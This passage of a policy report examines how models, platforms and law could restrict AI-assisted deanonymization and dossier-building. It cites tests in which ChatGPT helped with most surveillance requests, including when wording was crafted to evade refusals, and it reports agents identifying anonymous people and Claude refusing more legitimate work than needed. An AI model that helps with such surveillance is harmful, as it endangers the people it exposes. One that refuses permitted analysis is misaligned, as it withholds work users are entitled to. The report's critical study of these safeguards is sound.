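A newsroom could also test a draft by asking a model running on its own computers to identify the source. If the model names the technician, the draft needs to change. If the model can't identify the technician, the technician may still be in danger, because the hospital can use the shift schedule, which the model doesn't have.

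## Restricting the capability through models, platforms and law

A newspaper or hospital that runs a model on its own computers can search for someone, such as the newspaper's source, without anyone's permission. But most people use models hosted by a company, and the company can train those models to refuse. The case for this restriction assumes that companies can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, that a refusal makes a harmful search less likely to succeed, and that people whose requests are refused have no unrestricted substitute that works as well.

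### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. They also bar face recognition databases built without consent. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids customers to "track a person's physical location" without consent. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but allows exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm.

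These rules clearly cover a man who asks a chatbot to follow his former partner. It is harder to say whether they cover a dossier, because every race result and staff photograph in it may be public. A customer could argue that OpenAI's words "private or sensitive" don't apply, even if the finished dossier shows where someone lives and when they are out. Requiring consent also suits journalism poorly, because a soldier filmed shooting a prisoner won't agree to a reporter's search. Google's exception could cover that reporter, but only if Google can tell who is asking and why.

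### Can a model tell which requests are harmful?

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. In InferLink, the benchmark in which agents could match anonymous records to named people, even requests to identify someone included ordinary business reasons. In one example from Ko and colleagues, a user suspects a customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings and asks the agent to find that customer's record. A company that wanted to punish a critic could send the same message.

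Other requests are easy to recognize, and models still answer some of them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, released in October 2026, tested the free ChatGPT website with 110 requests between March and May of that year. The requests covered seven kinds of surveillance, such as profiling individuals, inferring private traits and planning camera networks. Half stated the task plainly, and the other half used wording designed to get around refusals. Each was sent in a new session without a login, as a first-time user would send it.

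One person read every response and recorded whether it gave substantive help, whether it mentioned law, policy or ethics, whether it suggested a lawful or more private alternative, and whether it refused but supplied something harmful anyway, such as code.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 others (73%). One of the plain requests was for a hidden audio surveillance system in an apartment, which has few innocent explanations. ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 17 requests in the category that covered profiling, locating and unmasking individuals. Its rate of help was lowest for disinformation and censorship (8 of 18) and highest for requests that combined several surveillance methods (11 of 12). The study concludes that ChatGPT failed to recognize the added risk of combining capabilities that seem harmless separately. This is a serious weakness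 for attribution and deanonymization, because a dossier causes harm by combining facts.

The 60% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because the researchers wrote and revised their requests by trial and error to find out what kinds of answers were possible. They also didn't test whether the advice worked or whether a web search would have given it as quickly. The difference between 60% and 73% is weak evidence about the effect of the special wording, because the two halves asked for different things. When the researchers repeated the 22 unsuccessful plain requests with a standard opening designed to weaken refusals, 8 succeeded, but some of those might have succeeded if repeated without it.

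The labels seem fairly consistent. Two AI judges, each using two sets of instructions, agreed with the human reader about whether ChatGPT had helped in 84.5% to 95.5% of the responses. But because the labels are yes-or-no, help with a school's camera plan counts the same as help with a plan for following dissidents.

Other companies' models may have similar gaps. Bits of Freedom's *Nieuw onderzoek laat zien* (2026) reports that the organization Aithos tested seven models, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, on eight scenarios and concluded that generative AI will knowingly violate human rights on request. The scenarios covered human rights in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about identification.

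The first premise is therefore partly true. Companies could train their models to refuse many more of the obvious cases than ChatGPT did in spring 2026, but training cannot make a model detect a purpose that the user has left out.

### What a refusal prevents

InferLink gives the clearest evidence that instructions can change what an agent does. Ko and colleagues told agents not to link records using attributes that the two tables shared, to refuse requests to identify a particular person, and to offer statistics about groups instead. The table shows the results before and after this instruction was added. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent completed the work.

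| | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis: person identified | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Harmless analysis: task score | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables: person identified | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables: task score | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.82 |

For harmless analysis, the instruction was a good tradeoff for Claude 4.5, which identified far fewer people and lost only 0.05 of its task score. GPT-5 lost twice as much, and it identified far fewer people than Claude even without the instruction. When a user named the target, Claude lost more than half of its task score but GPT-5 kept most of its score, so Claude probably refused more than necessary.

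The instruction also had the advantage of including a warning, which matched the test's design, that the agents would receive one set of identified data and one set of anonymous data. Files in an office rarely come with such a warning. The instruction protects an anonymous reviewer from being identified by an analyst accidentally, but whoever deploys an agent usually writes its standing instructions, so a manager could leave this one out.

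Refusals are weaker against someone determined to identify a person. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably block deanonymization, because each of the tasks involved looks harmless on its own. Refusals can still stop people who act on impulse. A man who asks a chatbot for his former partner's address may give up when it refuses, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

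### Open-weight models

How well an open-weight model substitutes for a hosted one depends on the task. Two open-weight models were among the most accurate in Wen and Li's tests, so refusals by the large US companies would have reduced a searcher's accuracy only slightly in those tests. Kimi K3 followed an instruction not to identify people, but someone running it privately could leave that instruction out.

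When asked to recognize from memory who wrote unpublished conference reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 named about eleven times as many reviewers as the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So for this task, a company that restricts its best model withholds a capability that people can't easily get elsewhere, at least until open-weight models catch up.

So the third premise is weakest for web search and strongest for recognizing writers. Refusals can delay misuse and make it harder, but someone whose life depends on staying hidden needs other protection too.

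### Tests before release

Frontier safety frameworks list the dangerous capabilities that AI developers test for. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. None of these versions tracks deanonymization or dossier-writing as a separate risk.

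OpenAI's framework omits deanonymization because the framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A stalker who finds someone's address causes harm far below that scale. A government that could unmask every anonymous critic might reach it, but only through many small harms, which a test of single cases would miss. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models must assess four named risks and also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could already assess deanonymization as a risk to fundamental rights.

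According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a priority misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for cyberattacks. This is sensible because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, though it can still change a hosted model's safeguards after release. The company would need to report costs and wrong names as well as successes, and to decide before testing what result would delay a release.

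Paleka and colleagues also asked their volunteers what an AI assistant should do when someone requests a profile of a person. In the questionnaire, 42% said it should usually refuse, 14% said it should usually help, and 44% chose neither. The volunteers had just read what an agent could find out about them, which probably made them more cautious than the general public. But they had also volunteered to have a dossier compiled on them, so the sample may be missing people who find the idea intolerable.

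### Vetted access and account monitoring

A company could reserve its strongest investigative tools for users it has vetted. OpenAI began such a program for security researchers in February 2026. For journalists, press cards would be a poor test, because freelancers often lack them and some governments give them to loyal outlets. The company would do better to check whether a second person approves each search, whether the newsroom keeps evidence, and whether anyone handles complaints from people the newsroom wrongly identifies.

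Vetting has a drawback for the newsroom too, because the company could see from its log whom the newspaper was investigating. A version that runs on the newspaper's own servers would avoid this, but the company could then no longer detect misuse.

Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single request reveals, such as hundreds of searches for the owners of accounts that criticize one politician. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* describes a case that monitoring caught. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights protests and was meant to report them to Chinese authorities.

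Individual stalkers are harder to catch because they are rare and need few searches. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to find someone to harm them. Among a million users, a monitor that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 5,000. Automatic bans would mostly affect innocent users, including abuse survivors checking what others could find out about them. A person would have to review the flags, which would mean reading thousands of private conversations.

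### Limits on search, platforms and data brokers

Finding a page about the person was the hardest step for the agents in Wen and Li's tests, so a search service could prevent many identifications by withholding such pages. For example, it could stop sending agents results from people-search sites and face search engines. This would most protect people the model can't identify without searching. A blanket block would also prevent legitimate searches, such as a tenant looking up a landlord.

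Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms should limit how quickly anyone can collect users' posts, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Such limits slow large searches. If a forum allowed 1,000 profiles a day, copying the roughly 89,000 accounts in the Hacker News test would take about three months. But someone interested only in tramline7 could open that profile on the first day. Limits also don't affect copies that already exist, and they hinder people who collect posts for good reasons. When Reddit cut off the archive Pushshift in 2023, many researchers lost their main source of old posts.

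Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use one state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their records, and brokers had to start processing the requests that August. Paleka and colleagues' agent used commercial databases, so deletion should shrink some dossiers, though nobody has measured by how much. Deletion would not have hidden the home address that the agent worked out from a family's email domain, and the law exempts much public-record information.

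### What EU law forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data even if it is public. If an employer in the EU orders a dossier on tramline7, it needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs tramline7's rights. It must collect no more than it needs, and it must normally tell tramline7 within a month that it holds data about them from sources other than tramline7. Information about health, religion or politics has stronger protection, but less so if the person has plainly made it public themselves.

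The GDPR also covers more data as identification gets easier. It does not apply to anonymous data, but whether data are anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Interviews that would have taken an expert a week to match to names might have passed as anonymous in 2018. If an agent can match them in four minutes for 50 cents, the same interviews may be personal data, and their publisher may have legal duties it didn't expect.

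The GDPR has large exceptions. It doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so a man who compiles a dossier on a neighbor and shows it to nobody may fall outside it, although stalking laws may still apply. EU countries set their own exemptions for journalism, and police work comes under a separate directive. AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible for each use of data. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by a French advisory council, warns that agents' growing autonomy calls into question how the legal framework works in practice and weakens users' control over where their data go.

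The EU AI Act adds bans on particular practices. They took effect on February 2, 2025, and fines for breaking them, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, became available that August. Three of the bans matter here:

- Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras.
- Nobody may use AI to sort people by their biometric data in order to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions.
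- Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

The first ban clearly targets indexes like Clearview's, but it covers only "untargeted" collection, so it does not apply to an agent that collects pictures of one named person. The third ban excludes searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates as high-risk. None of the three bans covers an agent that identifies tramline7 from writing about a centrifuge, so the GDPR is the more relevant law for most of the methods in the studies.

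European data protection law has been difficult to enforce against companies outside Europe. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 for building its database illegally. The French, Italian and Greek authorities had each already fined it €20 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. A European employer that ordered dossiers on its staff would find it much harder to ignore a fine.

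The exemptions are widest for governments. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says that police and migration authorities have many ways around the supposed bans, and that the Act does not protect people outside the EU, including the millions who apply for visas. eucrim's *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties* describes an exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk AI used by public authorities. In Britain, which is outside the EU, governments also keep exempting the intelligence agencies from many of the rules they pass, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*.

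### The gaps in US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Many states have one, but these laws typically exclude publicly available information, which is what an agent mostly uses. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the main federal anti-hacking law, but a site can still sue someone for breaking its terms of use.

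The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to regulating dossiers. An employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission and must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. The company that sells the report must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. But the Act was written for companies that compile reports for others. If a manager runs an agent on public pages and reads the results, the applicant may have none of these rights. If the manager then rejects them over a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name, they may never find out.

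Illinois gives people stronger rights over their face data. Companies need written consent to collect it, and people can sue companies that collect it without consent. Clearview settled a lawsuit under this law in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses in the United States. The state's law therefore restricted private access to face search nationwide, but police departments in other states could still buy it.

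Federal agencies face even fewer limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) reports that these agencies increasingly use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists, and asks Congress to protect free expression. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would not have limited what agencies may infer from public posts.

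### A tiered scheme

Since no single control works for everyone, a company could set its response by three features of a request: who the target is, how precise the answer would be, and how many people it covers. One version would look like this:

| Tier | Requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old photographs, landscapes, the user's own accounts, officials' public acts | Answer |
| 2 | One named person's work or public role, for a stated purpose | Answer with sources, leave out home and family |
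| 3 | The owner of one pseudonymous account, or the exact site of a violent incident | Vetted users only, with a log |
| 4 | A private person's home or whereabouts, or the owners of many accounts | Refuse |

Four requests show where it works and where it strains.

A woman uploads a photo of her grandparents on a beach in 1962 and asks where it was taken. The scheme allows an exact answer, because revealing where they were sixty years ago puts nobody at risk. A rule against all precise geolocation would have blocked the answer without protecting anyone.

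A man uploads yesterday's selfie of a woman outside an apartment building and asks which city it shows. Because he wants only the city, a scheme based solely on precision would allow an answer. But if she has fled a violent partner, revealing even the city could put her in danger. Recent pictures of private people therefore belong in tier 4 even when the user wants only a rough location. As a result, a woman who wants to test her own selfie is also refused, unless she can prove that the picture comes from her account.

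In the third request, a reporter suspects that a pseudonymous account defending the hospital belongs to its laboratory director. The request has one target and the posts concern the director's public duties, so a vetted newsroom could proceed under tier 3, but an equally careful freelancer without vetted access could not. This is unfair and would sometimes protect the director. The company could reduce the problem by letting press associations or universities sponsor freelancers.

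Finally, the hospital asks an agent to search for the anonymous accounts of all forty people on its night shift. It has a real leak to investigate, but at least 39 of them probably had nothing to do with it, so under the scheme the model refuses. The model could offer to analyze the log of who opened the patient records, which is better evidence and exposes nobody's private life. To apply the limit on scale, the company would have to count requests across the hospital's accounts, since forty separate searches would do the same harm as one large one. The scheme would not protect anyone if the hospital used an open-weight model instead. Staff in the EU could still complain to a data protection authority, but in most of the United States they would have much less legal recourse and might never find out about the search.
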